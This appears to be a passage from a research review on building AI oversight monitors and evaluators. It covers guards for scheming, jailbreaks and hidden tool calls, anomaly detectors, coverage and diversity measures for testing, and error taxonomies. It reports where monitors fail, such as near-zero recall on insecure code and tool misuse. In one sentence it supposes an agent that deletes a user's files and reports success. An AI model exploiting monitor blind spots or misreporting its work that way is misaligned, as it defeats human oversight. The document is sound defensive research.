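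Scheming was the only failure on which the all-but-one guard beat the union with all six models, by 5 to 34 points. It beat the union on hidden tool calls with four models, but with the largest Qwen model it caught only 0.5% of them. It lost to the union on controlling behaviour with all six models and on jailbreaks with five. Recall on insecure code was at most 10.2%. The guard may do better on scheming because the assistant states its bad intentions in the text, so a guard trained on several kinds of bad intent can recognise another. A security hole is a technical detail that nothing in the other training sets would teach a guard to look for.

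The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single guard, which was trained on the mixed sets. Each of the six guards in the union may raise false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may raise them on as many as 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%. When Feng and colleagues let the original guard flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1%, its published average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. The single guard's small deficits on sycophancy and controlling behaviour are therefore weak evidence that mixing the sets does harm. However, the single guard was also trained on more failures in total than any of the six, so the comparison confuses amount with variety, as ProofVerifier's ablation does.

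Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone, and the results for insecure code and missing tools support this. But the rise from 31.3% to 51.8% is large enough that a developer who can collect six more kinds of failure has good reason to do so, even though they can't predict which unforeseen failures the new guard will catch.

### Telling the monitor what to look for

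Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, report a more hopeful result. They trained monitors to recognise users who wanted help with cyberattacks, then tested them on spotting AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had requested. The monitors gained 75% of the improvement that direct training on such agents would have given. Here too, training on less closely related tasks, such as chemical harm or the sentiment of film reviews, transferred less. When some examples of dangerous agents were available, adding cyberattack data kept improving the monitor even at a ratio of 14 to 1.

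Their monitors had an advantage over the MOOD guards because each received a written question, such as whether the AI did anything dangerous, and the question changed with the task. A guard that only outputs safe or unsafe has to learn what counts as unsafe from its training examples. A written question can define a new failure without examples, and Guo and colleagues' results with Jev also depend on naming the failure in the question. But the developer must know which failure to name, and a general phrase like "anything dangerous" may not cover flattery.

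Training on one task can also make a monitor worse at answering the question it is given. Martin and Roger trained a monitor to detect harmful requests, then gave it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Another monitor, trained to flag only cyberattacks, also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. Further training on general instructions largely removed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Flagging other kinds of harm might be useful in a guard meant to catch unforeseen harms, but it would raise false alarms in one meant to detect a specific kind.

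For some failures, the conversation alone doesn't show what went wrong, so more examples or a better question won't be enough. Guo and colleagues included a benchmark in which a response counts as a failure if it reveals one of a list of secrets. Jev's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when they supplied the list. A lack of information doesn't explain why MOOD's guards missed the "Gym Beats" playlist failure, since the tool's error message is in the conversation.

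### Detecting unfamiliarity itself

Feng and colleagues propose pairing the guard with a detector that responds to anything unlike the safe training conversations. They tested several such detectors, which need no examples of failure.

One detector uses perplexity, measured by a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations word by word. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words that come next, and the detector averages it over the whole conversation. This works well for sycophancy, because the gushing language runs through the entire reply, but badly when the fault occupies only a few words. In one missing-tools example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Nearly every word is ordinary, so the average hardly rises.

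Another detector uses the guard's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict. Feng and colleagues recorded the vector of activations at the last word-piece of each safe training conversation, then calculated the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations h, the Mahalanobis distance is

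D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much safe conversations vary along it. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 0.5 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A shift of 2 units then counts as a distance of 0.5 along the first axis but 4 along the second, where safe conversations almost never vary that much.

The guard's score and the detector's score are on different scales, so Feng and colleagues add them with a weight λ:

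S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_detector(x).

They choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar failures at the 1% false-alarm rate. They use no unseen failures to choose it, which is necessary for the test to represent unforeseen failures.

| Monitor | Published average | Seven unseen sets | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
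| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Using both detectors together raised recall on six of the seven unseen sets, with the largest gain on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 70.0%. Recall remained below 3% on insecure code and both kinds of tool misuse. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard without them. A group of five guards did not help because its members, which should disagree about unfamiliar conversations, gave nearly the same scores.

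Adding a detector raised performance on unseen failures by 8 points, less than the 20 points gained by training on the six other failure sets. However, a detector needs only safe conversations, while the larger training set needs labelled examples of every added failure. A developer could use both. Loosening the guard's threshold also helps. With 2% false alarms allowed, the guard alone reached 44.1% on the published average, almost as much as the guard with the Mahalanobis detector reached at 1%. The combined monitors did better still at 2%, so the detectors provide a benefit that a looser threshold alone does not.

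There is some dispute about whether detectors should use a guard's activations to identify unfamiliar inputs. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on supervised classifiers, points out that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other. The model learns features that separate cats from dogs, and these need not separate either from aeroplanes. On this view, a guard trained on safe and unsafe chats could represent a new failure as if it were a safe chat, and the detector would miss it.

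Feng and colleagues' results support both sides. The trained guard's activations worked better than the original pretrained model's, with published averages of 44.8% and 39.4%, but the advantage was large only for activations at the last position. The other five versions they tried, including the average over all positions, scored between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard alone. They compared the versions on the test sets, so if they used that comparison to choose one, the 44.8% is a little too high.

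A plot of the activations of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard also partly supports the objection. Familiar conversations lie mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling behaviour fall along the same line, so they are hard for the detector to identify as unusual. Insecure code and tool misuse lie further from the line and had the largest relative gains from the detector, but those gains were tiny in absolute terms, with recall on insecure code rising from 0.0% to 3.2%.

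### Harmless conversations that look unfamiliar

The Mahalanobis detector's false alarms on Swahili show a drawback of this approach. The method limits false alarms to 1% only on familiar safe conversations and sets no limit for unfamiliar harmless ones. Feng and colleagues removed most of the Swahili false alarms by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, and this did not reduce average recall. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once someone has checked that the conversations are harmless.

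The repair takes little effort, but it covers only one known case. Other harmless novelties, such as a new programming language, a new tool or new slang, might each need their own examples. None of the unsafe test sets is in Swahili, so the stable recall doesn't show whether the repaired monitor would catch a harmful Swahili conversation. Once Swahili no longer counts as unusual, catching one depends mainly on the guard. One alternative, asking an instruction-tuned model how uncertain it was about a conversation, gave a smaller gain, to a published average of 41.2%, but flagged only 1.1% of the harmless Swahili.

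Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and rely on unfamiliarity alone to decide what to flag. Their system learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It embeds each new text with three models, measures its position relative to its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts, and flags texts in unusual positions. They report that the performance of a version trained only on safe English text varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages, which seems to contradict the Swahili result.

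The two tests measure different things. In Ganguly and colleagues' main evaluations, the harmful texts come from each benchmark, while the safe ones come from a held-out part of their own safe collection. A system that flagged every text in a foreign language would do very well on harmful foreign texts, because the safe texts resemble its training data. Fomin found that classifiers can recognise which dataset a text comes from, which suggests that this is a serious concern. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods on a benchmark of harmless prompts that language models and safety systems might wrongly refuse, so their system must be doing more than recognising datasets. But that comparison doesn't measure how often the system flags harmless text in a language it hasn't learned.

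An alarm from any of these detectors means only that a conversation is unlike the safe training data, so someone still has to read the conversation. If it is harmless, it can be added to the detector's safe examples, as the 20 Swahili conversations were. If it contains a failure that nobody had listed, it can be added to the guard's own training data as the first labelled example of a new failure mode.

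## Do diverse test inputs find more faults in neural networks?

The detectors in MOOD score one conversation at a time, but a developer choosing data has to judge a whole set of examples. Before anyone reads the set, the developer would like a number that predicts how many different failures it will expose. Software testers have looked for such a number for decades. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) traces the search to 1975, when Goodenough and Gerhart asked what makes a test adequate. The usual answer is a coverage criterion, which lists the elements a set of tests must exercise. Coverage is the share of those elements that the tests do exercise. Researchers have since checked whether high coverage or varied inputs go with more faults found in ordinary programs, image classifiers and language models.

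### Full coverage with the bug still there

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces, so an "if" is fully covered only when tests have made its condition both true and false. The five-line program below should average the whole numbers from low to high and return −1 when low is greater than high.

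```
def average(low, high):
    total = 0
    for k in range(low, high + 1):
        total += k
    return total / (high - low + 1)
```

The single test average(1, 5) runs every line and gets the right answer, 3. The only decision is whether the loop continues or stops, and this test produces both outcomes. Statement and branch coverage are therefore both 100%. But average(7, 5) returns 0 instead of −1, and average(7, 6) crashes because it divides by zero. The programmer forgot the line that handles these cases, and no count of the program's lines can include a missing one. (The program simplifies an example that Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, use to argue for a different criterion.)

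Hamidi and colleagues measured how well choosing tests by coverage finds faults in code written by language models. They collected 6,066 faulty Python programs, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed. They then repeatedly drew small suites from a pool of tests written by a language model, each with the same coverage as the whole pool. On average, suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen by a criterion based on deliberately inserted bugs 32.2%. Choosing tests by coverage was little better than choosing the same number at random.

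A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs on it. The test detects the fault only if it also contains the right expected answer, and the suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong expected answers, since a language model that sees faulty code tends to treat the code's behaviour as correct. Wrong labels can cause the same problem in oversight training data, even when the dataset covers every kind of flawed proof, because a flawed proof labelled correct trains the evaluator to accept the flaw.

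### Two formulas for the spread of a set

Because a neural network has no readable lines of logic to count, testers have counted the neurons that the inputs activate, or measured only how much the inputs differ from one another. Measures of the inputs usually start from a similarity matrix K, where K_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of inputs i and j.

Geometric diversity is the determinant of this matrix. If V is the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, each scaled to length 1, then

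G = det(V Vᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embeddings. Perpendicular edges give the largest volume, and two nearly parallel edges flatten the box to almost nothing.

Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It adapts the effective number exp(H) to items that are partly alike. With n items, the score uses the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n:

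VS = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)).

Each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of n perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the category shares in the entropy formula. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of such measures, the score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when all their embeddings are perpendicular to each other.

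An example with three texts shows how the two formulas behave. Suppose texts 1 and 3 have similarity s, and text 2 has similarity 0 to both. The determinant of K is then 1 − s², and the eigenvalues of K/3 are (1 + s)/3, (1 − s)/3 and 1/3.

| Text 3 | s | Geometric diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to text 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Somewhat similar | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Nearly the same | 0.96 | 0.08 | 2.02 |
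| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 1.89 |

The value 0.96 is the similarity Frias found for the reversed drug instruction. Texts 1 and 2 alone have a Vendi score of 2, so adding the reversed instruction raises the score by only 0.02. Geometric diversity falls from 1 to 0.08, because any near-duplicate flattens the box. Geometric diversity is therefore suitable only for comparing sets of the same size.

Neither formula requires embeddings. If two flawed outputs have similarity 1 when they show the same failure mode and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are the shares of the failure modes, and the Vendi score equals the effective number of failure modes. A developer could also use values in between. For example, Kapoor and Khan's "off by one" and "off by one boundary" could have a similarity of 0.8, and if they were equally common, they would together count as about 1.4 failure modes. This avoids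 either merging the categories or treating them as wholly different, though someone still has to label the outputs and choose the 0.8.

### Image classifiers

The strongest evidence for embedding diversity comes from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They studied six pairings of a classifier with an image dataset. The images showed handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, or animals and vehicles, and the classifiers classified 83% to 88% of them correctly. They embedded each image by running it through VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network, and recording 512 numbers from one of its later layers.

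They first checked whether their diversity measures rose as a set of images became obviously more varied. They started with 100 images from one class and swapped in images from other classes, one class at a time, up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step, so it tracks the image equivalent of topical diversity. They dropped a compression distance like the one Tieman and Markou used on text because its average barely changed, staying between 0.9895 and 0.9913.

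Counting faults was harder because a hundred misclassified images may all have the same cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore grouped the errors. They described each misclassified image by its 512 VGG-16 numbers, its true class and the class the model had predicted. After reducing these descriptions to fewer dimensions, they ran a clustering algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and discards scattered points. They counted each cluster as one fault, which gave 85 to 187 faults per pairing.

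For each pairing, they then drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They compared the number of faults in each set with its diversity and with its scores on seven coverage criteria based on the classifier's internal activations. The simplest of these criteria is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a chosen threshold.

| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation |
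|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 of 30 |
| Best of the seven internal criteria | 5 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |

The standard deviation probably did worse because it can be large when the images form two tight clumps far apart, even though the set contains only two kinds of image. Geometric diversity is low for such a set because near-duplicates within each clump shrink the volume it measures. It can also be calculated without labels or access to the classifier.

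For four of the six pairings, the rank correlations between geometric diversity and faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. Those between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. With a modest correlation of 0.3, picking the more diverse of two random sets would find more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random. But random sets of the same size do not differ much in diversity, so a set built to maximise diversity might do considerably better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues leave that experiment for later work.

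The correlations for geometric diversity also vary surprisingly little. Such a correlation, computed from 60 sets, has a standard error of about 0.12. The 20 values for neuron coverage vary by about that much, but the 20 values for geometric diversity have a standard deviation below 0.04. The reason is unclear, but it would be unwise to count the 30 settings as 30 independent confirmations.

### Is the correlation partly built in?

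Geometric diversity measures how widely a test set spreads through VGG-16's feature space, and the faults it is compared with are mostly clusters in the same space. A set that spreads widely will tend to reach more clusters, whether or not they correspond to real faults.

In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of images misclassified, which makes this worry more serious. The diverse sets apparently contained errors from more clusters, but not more errors. Covering more clusters is valuable if the clusters are distinct faults, but if they are only regions of VGG-16's feature space, it is close to true by definition that diverse sets cover more of them.

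Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether spread alone could explain the main result. For two of the classifiers, they clustered the whole test set, including the correctly classified images, and counted how many of these general clusters each random set reached. If spread were the explanation, sets that reached more general clusters should also have contained more faults. The eight correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was significantly positive, so they concluded that spread was not a confounding factor.

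This check weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because it leaves out geometric diversity. The number of general clusters may be a much cruder measure of spread, so it could fail to predict faults even if the correlation were partly built in. A more direct check would repeat the main experiment with sham faults. The researchers would take as many correctly classified images as there were misclassified ones and cluster them by the same method. If geometric diversity predicted the number of sham clusters just as well, the original correlation would be little evidence about faults. The researchers could also measure diversity with one network and cluster the errors with another.

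There is better evidence that the clusters are meaningful. For each of two classifiers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest clusters of images it had misclassified. For each cluster, they retrained the classifier on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out images from the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
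|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Training on one kind of failure fixed that kind at more than twice the rate of other kinds. This may be the study's most useful result for evaluator data, since it measures how much learning carries over between failure modes. The figures for the other kinds probably overstate the carry-over. The images a classifier gets wrong vary between training runs, so retraining on the original data alone would also fix some of these failures.

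Aghababaeyan and colleagues expect the true correlation between diversity and faults to be higher than they measured, because counting clusters only approximates the number of faults. Random clustering mistakes would weaken the correlation, but using the same features to measure diversity and count faults would strengthen it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Given the retraining results, diverse image sets probably still find somewhat more distinct faults, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

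### Neuron coverage in language models

Neuron coverage did poorly on images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in *Antidote or Placebo?* whether it does better on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used seven criteria, some at several thresholds, for eleven versions in total. Their main tables cover three models (BERT, T5 and Llama 2), giving 33 configurations.

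They first tested the criteria on three sets of texts whose variety they controlled. The first had 5,000 real texts, the second had 5,000 texts made by repeatedly altering a small subset of the first, and the third was a larger set made in the same way as the second. A criterion that tracks variety should rank the real texts first, the larger altered set second and the smaller altered set last. The criteria produced this order in 26 of the 33 configurations, compared with the five or six expected from random ordering. On translation and summarisation tasks, the order held in 18 of 22.

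To test the effect of category variety, they compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 configurations. With a strict threshold, for example, BERT's neuron coverage rose from 59.0% to 67.5% to 83.0%. Most of the exceptions involved loose thresholds, at which coverage was already close to 100% for every set.

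These tests are a little easier to pass than they look, because adding inputs can't lower the scores on most of the criteria. But going from one class to two keeps the number of texts constant, and coverage still changes, so neuron coverage does reflect something like topical diversity.

To find out whether coverage also responds to errors, Ren and colleagues altered texts. Some changes, such as "How" to "Htow", left the model's answer unchanged, and they called these noise. Others, such as "medicine" to "medicwne", made the model give a wrong answer. Adding either kind of altered text to the originals raised coverage. The texts that caused wrong answers raised it by only 0.32% more than the noise did, or 0.28% in the more detailed calculation. On that calculation, noise alone produced about 97% of the increase.

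The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to help find errors. Nearly all of the rise in coverage came from the texts being new, and would have occurred even if the model had answered them all correctly. Many earlier studies lacked the noise condition, so researchers would have seen coverage rise after adding erroneous inputs and could have concluded that the criterion responds to errors.

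Neuron coverage was more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts at random and found 1,589 that made a model answer wrongly. In guided searches, they kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again.

| Search | Texts causing a wrong answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random alterations | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by unusually high activations | 1,801 |
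| Guided by unusually high or low activations | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined search found 29% more errors than the random search, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract reports this gain as 4.56%, but the introduction reports it as 3.35%, which matches none of the results. Neuron coverage alone gained 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a weak signal builds up as the search repeatedly keeps promising texts. Another possible explanation is that a guided search alters some texts many times, and heavily altered texts are more likely to confuse a model, regardless of why the search kept them. The study's random baseline alters the original texts, so its outputs may contain fewer changes.

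In *LeCov*, an earlier study of language models, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) used a baseline that deals with this problem by deciding at random which altered prompts to keep and alter again. They report that searches guided by coverage triggered more false or toxic answers than this baseline. Their nine coverage criteria measure attention, neuron activations and the model's uncertainty, and scores on nearly all of them rose as the test prompts covered more categories. On Llama 2 7B, for example, one attention measure rose from 0.183 with one category to 0.293 with all categories. The study had no noise condition like Ren's, so its results don't show whether the criteria respond to errors or only to novelty.

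### Covering the requirements instead of the code

Tambon and colleagues come closer to counting the possible failures with prompt coverage, the share of the requirements in a programming request that the tests check. For the averaging program, the requirement "return −1 when low is greater than high" would remain uncovered until someone wrote a test such as average(7, 5). That test would not increase line coverage, since it runs no new line.

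The method first splits the request into separate requirements. For each test, a language model judges whether the test follows from the request, and the method records how surprising the model finds the answer "yes". It then repeats the question while forcing the model to pay more attention to one requirement. The test covers requirement R if

surprise(with R emphasised) − surprise(without emphasis) < τ,

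where the threshold τ is zero or slightly below it. The idea is that emphasising a requirement makes a test less surprising if the test checks that requirement, and more surprising if the emphasis is a distraction.

Tambon and colleagues collected faulty programs whose bugs had escaped an initial set of tests, and asked GPT-4.1-nano to write more tests. They gave it either the faulty program, marking the lines that the initial tests had not covered, or the request, marking the requirements that those tests had not covered.

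| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Detected with code coverage | Detected with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

Prompt coverage detected about two and a half times as many faults. Tambon and colleagues describe this as over 30% more faults, but the difference is over 30 percentage points.

The two conditions differ in more than the coverage measure, though. The model works from the requirements in the prompt condition, but in the code condition it sees a faulty program, which can mislead it about the right answer, as in Hamidi and colleagues' experiment. To separate the benefit of prompt coverage from that of reading the requirements, Tambon and colleagues would need a third condition that shows the requirements without marking coverage. Wrong expected answers can't explain the whole gap, because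 prompt coverage also triggered more faults on HumanEval+ (81 against 54), and triggering a fault doesn't depend on the expected answer.

The paper's other experiment better isolates the effect of prompt coverage. It used random sets of existing tests and controlled for set size. With three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 15 or 39 percentage points on HumanEval+, depending on which model calculated the coverage. On LiveCodeBench, whose requests embed the requirements in a story, the gain was 7 or 9 points. The benefit shrank as the sets grew. Prompt coverage thus seems to help most when the requirements are easy to list and only a few tests can be run.

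### From testing a model to training an evaluator

None of these researchers trained an evaluator. Their results apply most directly to an evaluator's test set, since an evaluator is a neural network whose faults are misses and false alarms. A developer who can inspect only 300 of an evaluator's judgements might choose a set with high geometric diversity, measured on embeddings of the prompt and output together. If the result for images carried over, this set would expose somewhat more kinds of mistake than a random one.

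There is good reason to doubt that the link between input diversity and fault detection would carry over fully to AI evaluators. An image classifier's mistakes depend on the image's appearance, which VGG-16 features describe fairly well. But a proof with one false lemma has nearly the same embedding as the sound proof, so a test set chosen for diverse embeddings could easily leave out the comparison that would expose the evaluator's weakness.

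Training also needs a different kind of dataset from testing. A tester counts a thousand examples of the same missed failure as one fault, but an evaluator may need many of those examples before it learns to catch the failure. Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained their classifiers only on the largest clusters, partly because the smaller ones had too few images. A dataset that maximises diversity for a fixed number of examples could include every failure mode but have too few examples of each for an evaluator to learn any of them.

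Embedding diversity is more promising when the examples already have failure labels. A developer could take 500 proofs labeled as applying a theorem without checking its conditions, then choose 100 whose embeddings are far apart. The chosen proofs would all contain the error but vary in subject and wording, so an evaluator trained on them should be less likely to associate the error with a particular topic.

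Developers could also use Ren and colleagues' noise condition to check a diversity measure before spending money on training. They would add flawed versions of some correct answers to a dataset and record how much the measure rises, then repeat the test with harmless rewordings of the same answers in place of the flawed versions. A measure that rises as much for the rewordings is responding to new text rather than to flaws. If ordinary text embeddings behave as they did on the Carnot answers, a Vendi score based on them would probably rise more for the rewordings.

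## Building a list of failure modes from observed errors

Red-teamers often start from harm categories written in advance when they label failures, and specialised taxonomies exist for tasks such as reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Another approach is to collect errors that models have made and sort them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) automates the sorting with a method called ErrorMap. The method produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories, from the mistakes of 83 models on 35 datasets.

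ErrorMap first analyzes wrong answers one at a time. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers by other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and identifies the first major error. It then writes a short summary and gives the error a title in its own words. One question asked for all positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. The evaluated model found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one as its final answer and never ruled out other solutions. gpt-oss-120b titled this error "Incomplete solution set".

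Only the titles go to the grouping stage. The model reads a batch of up to 500 titles, with a count for each, and proposes at most 25 categories with descriptions. It revises the categories as it reads further batches, then reviews the list for overlaps. In a separate pass, it assigns each title to the best-fitting category, or to "Other" if none fits. The process is then repeated inside each category to produce subcategories, down to three levels.

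To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. The largest category was "Missing Required Element", at 15.6% of the errors. For example, a user asked what a Parkinson's drug contains, and the answer explained what the drug is for but left out the inactive ingredients. Misread instructions made up 11.5% of the errors and faulty logic 9.1%. The errors are fairly evenly spread, with an effective number of categories, calculated from the published shares, of about 13.4 out of 17. ErrorMap records only the first major error in each answer, so later independent errors are not counted.

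### How well the list fits the errors

To measure coverage, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tried to place each of 7,049 wrong answers in the list, and 95.2% fitted. Most of the remainder belonged to small or uninformative categories that they had left out of ErrorAtlas, and a few dozen errors were too unclear to analyse. (The number in "Other" is uncertain. The text gives one error, but the published table gives 0.8%, or about 56.)

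This coverage figure is weak evidence about failures that the sample missed. The list was tested on the same errors that produced it, so a failure absent from them can't lower the score. Some categories are also broad enough to fit almost any error. "Logical Reasoning Error", for instance, covers any failure "in logical inference, deduction, or applying correct reasoning steps". When the developers of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, they put 10% in "Other". ErrorMap's five categories for the same benchmark left no need for an "Other", which could mean that its list was better or that the model more readily put errors in categories that didn't fit.

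The accuracy check was also fairly easy. A different model received an error, its assigned category and another category drawn at random, and chose the category that fitted better. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a random alternative usually fits the error poorly. Choosing between "Computation Error" and "Inappropriate Refusal" for a botched multiplication doesn't show whether the list's similar categories, such as "Computation Error" and "Counting Error", can be told apart.

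The robustness checks are more revealing. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt that produces the titles, then compared 100 of the new titles with the originals by hand. In 25 cases the new title described a different error. The other 75 described the same error more or less specifically, or overlapped in part. (Embeddings were a poor guide here too. "Missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" had a similarity of only 0.21.)

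They also rebuilt the whole list twice. The rebuild with a 15% sample and a reworded prompt matched 15 of the 17 original categories, while the one with a 5% sample and a smaller model matched only 9. The matching was generous, since it paired "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling". The larger rebuild missed the two rarest categories in ErrorAtlas, which were flagging an error that doesn't exist and failing to notice one that does. Those are the false alarms and misses of a model that checks other work, so a developer studying evaluators would particularly want to keep them.

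### Estimating what the sample missed

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses the unseen part directly. If a sample of n errors contains f₁ types that occur exactly once, then

share of further errors that are of unseen types ≈ f₁ / n.

If 12 types each appear only once in a sample of 200 errors, the estimated chance that the next error is of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. This works because if you remove each error in turn, its type is missing from the other 199 in only those 12 cases. So 6% of the errors would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest, and the next error should be new about as often.

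The estimate is rough for a small sample. If f₂ types occur exactly twice, its standard error is approximately

√(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n.

With five types seen twice, this gives 2.3 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. Inconsistent labels also distort the estimate. If a model gives a familiar error an unusual title, as gpt-oss-120b might have done in some of those 25 cases, the error looks like a new type and raises f₁.

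Good-Turing also assumes that future errors come from the same source as the sample, with the same frequencies. In ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found only two formatting errors (0.07%) among 2,744 errors on three hard reasoning benchmarks, but formatting errors made up 7.7% of errors across the 35 datasets. A developer who sampled only the reasoning benchmarks could get a very low Good-Turing estimate and then find formatting errors a hundred times as common in another application. A new model, a new kind of user or training against the evaluator can also change the source of errors.

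Even when the source stays the same, the estimate measures only the share of errors that belong to unseen types, not how much damage they do. A type that makes up one error in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 200. If each such error does 1,000 times the damage of an ordinary one, the type causes about half of the total damage. An agent that occasionally deletes a user's files and reports success could do more harm that way than through all its formatting mistakes. Larger random samples are an inefficient way to find such failures, so developers also search for them deliberately.

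### Where one failure mode ends and the next begins

The estimate also depends on how finely the list divides the errors. The smallest ErrorAtlas category contains about 49 of the sampled errors, so no category occurs exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. The formula would give a much higher figure for the free-form titles of the same errors, because a title as specific as "Misinterpretation of Historical Context Leading to Wrong Policy Choice" probably occurs only once in 7,049.

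A training set's coverage also changes with the list. Suppose a list has ten failure modes and a dataset contains five of them, so its coverage is 50%. Merging two of the missing modes into modes the dataset already contains raises coverage to five out of eight, or 63%. Splitting one of the covered modes into three, of which the dataset contains only one, lowers it to five out of twelve, or 42%. A real category that could be split this way is "Computation Error", whose subcategories include misapplied formulas, floating-point precision errors and wrongly assigned parameter values. A dataset in which every computation error is a misapplied formula covers the category but misses at least two of its subcategories.

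Reporting coverage at two levels of a fixed list helps, but developers still have to choose the levels. For an evaluator's training data, a sensible test is to group two errors together if training on one teaches the evaluator to catch the other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran a test of this kind by retraining image classifiers, and their clusters did fairly well on it. Testing every pair of categories would take a lot of training, but a developer could test only the pairs they are unsure about merging.

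By this standard, the right list may differ between evaluators. A strong model might treat all misapplied formulas as one problem, while a weak one has to learn each formula separately.

### Finding new error types automatically

A fixed list of failure modes goes out of date when a model or the way people use it changes. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) presents SEEED, a system that sorts faulty chatbot replies into known error types and groups the rest into new ones.

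SEEED first has a language model summarise the dialogue, emphasising whatever went wrong in the last reply. Two small encoders turn the dialogue and the summary into embeddings, and another layer combines them. SEEED trains the encoders on dialogues with error labels, pulling examples of the same error type together and pushing different types apart. Training emphasises examples that a clustering algorithm has put in the wrong group. At test time, clustering assigns each dialogue to a group, and a language model names and defines any group that matches no known error type.

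To test this, Petrak and colleagues withheld from training two, four or six of the nine error types in each dataset. The table shows the results for two datasets of synthetic dialogues. GPT-4o received definitions of all nine types, but examples of only those that weren't withheld.

| Dataset | Types withheld | SEEED, known types | SEEED, withheld types | GPT-4o, withheld types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
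| FEDI-Error | 2 | 41% | 34% | 11% |
| FEDI-Error | 4 | 48% | 22% | 17% |
| FEDI-Error | 6 | 64% | 26% | 17% |
| Soda-Eval | 2 | 41% | 39% | 0% |
| Soda-Eval | 4 | 49% | 30% | 19% |
| Soda-Eval | 6 | 61% | 32% | 31% |

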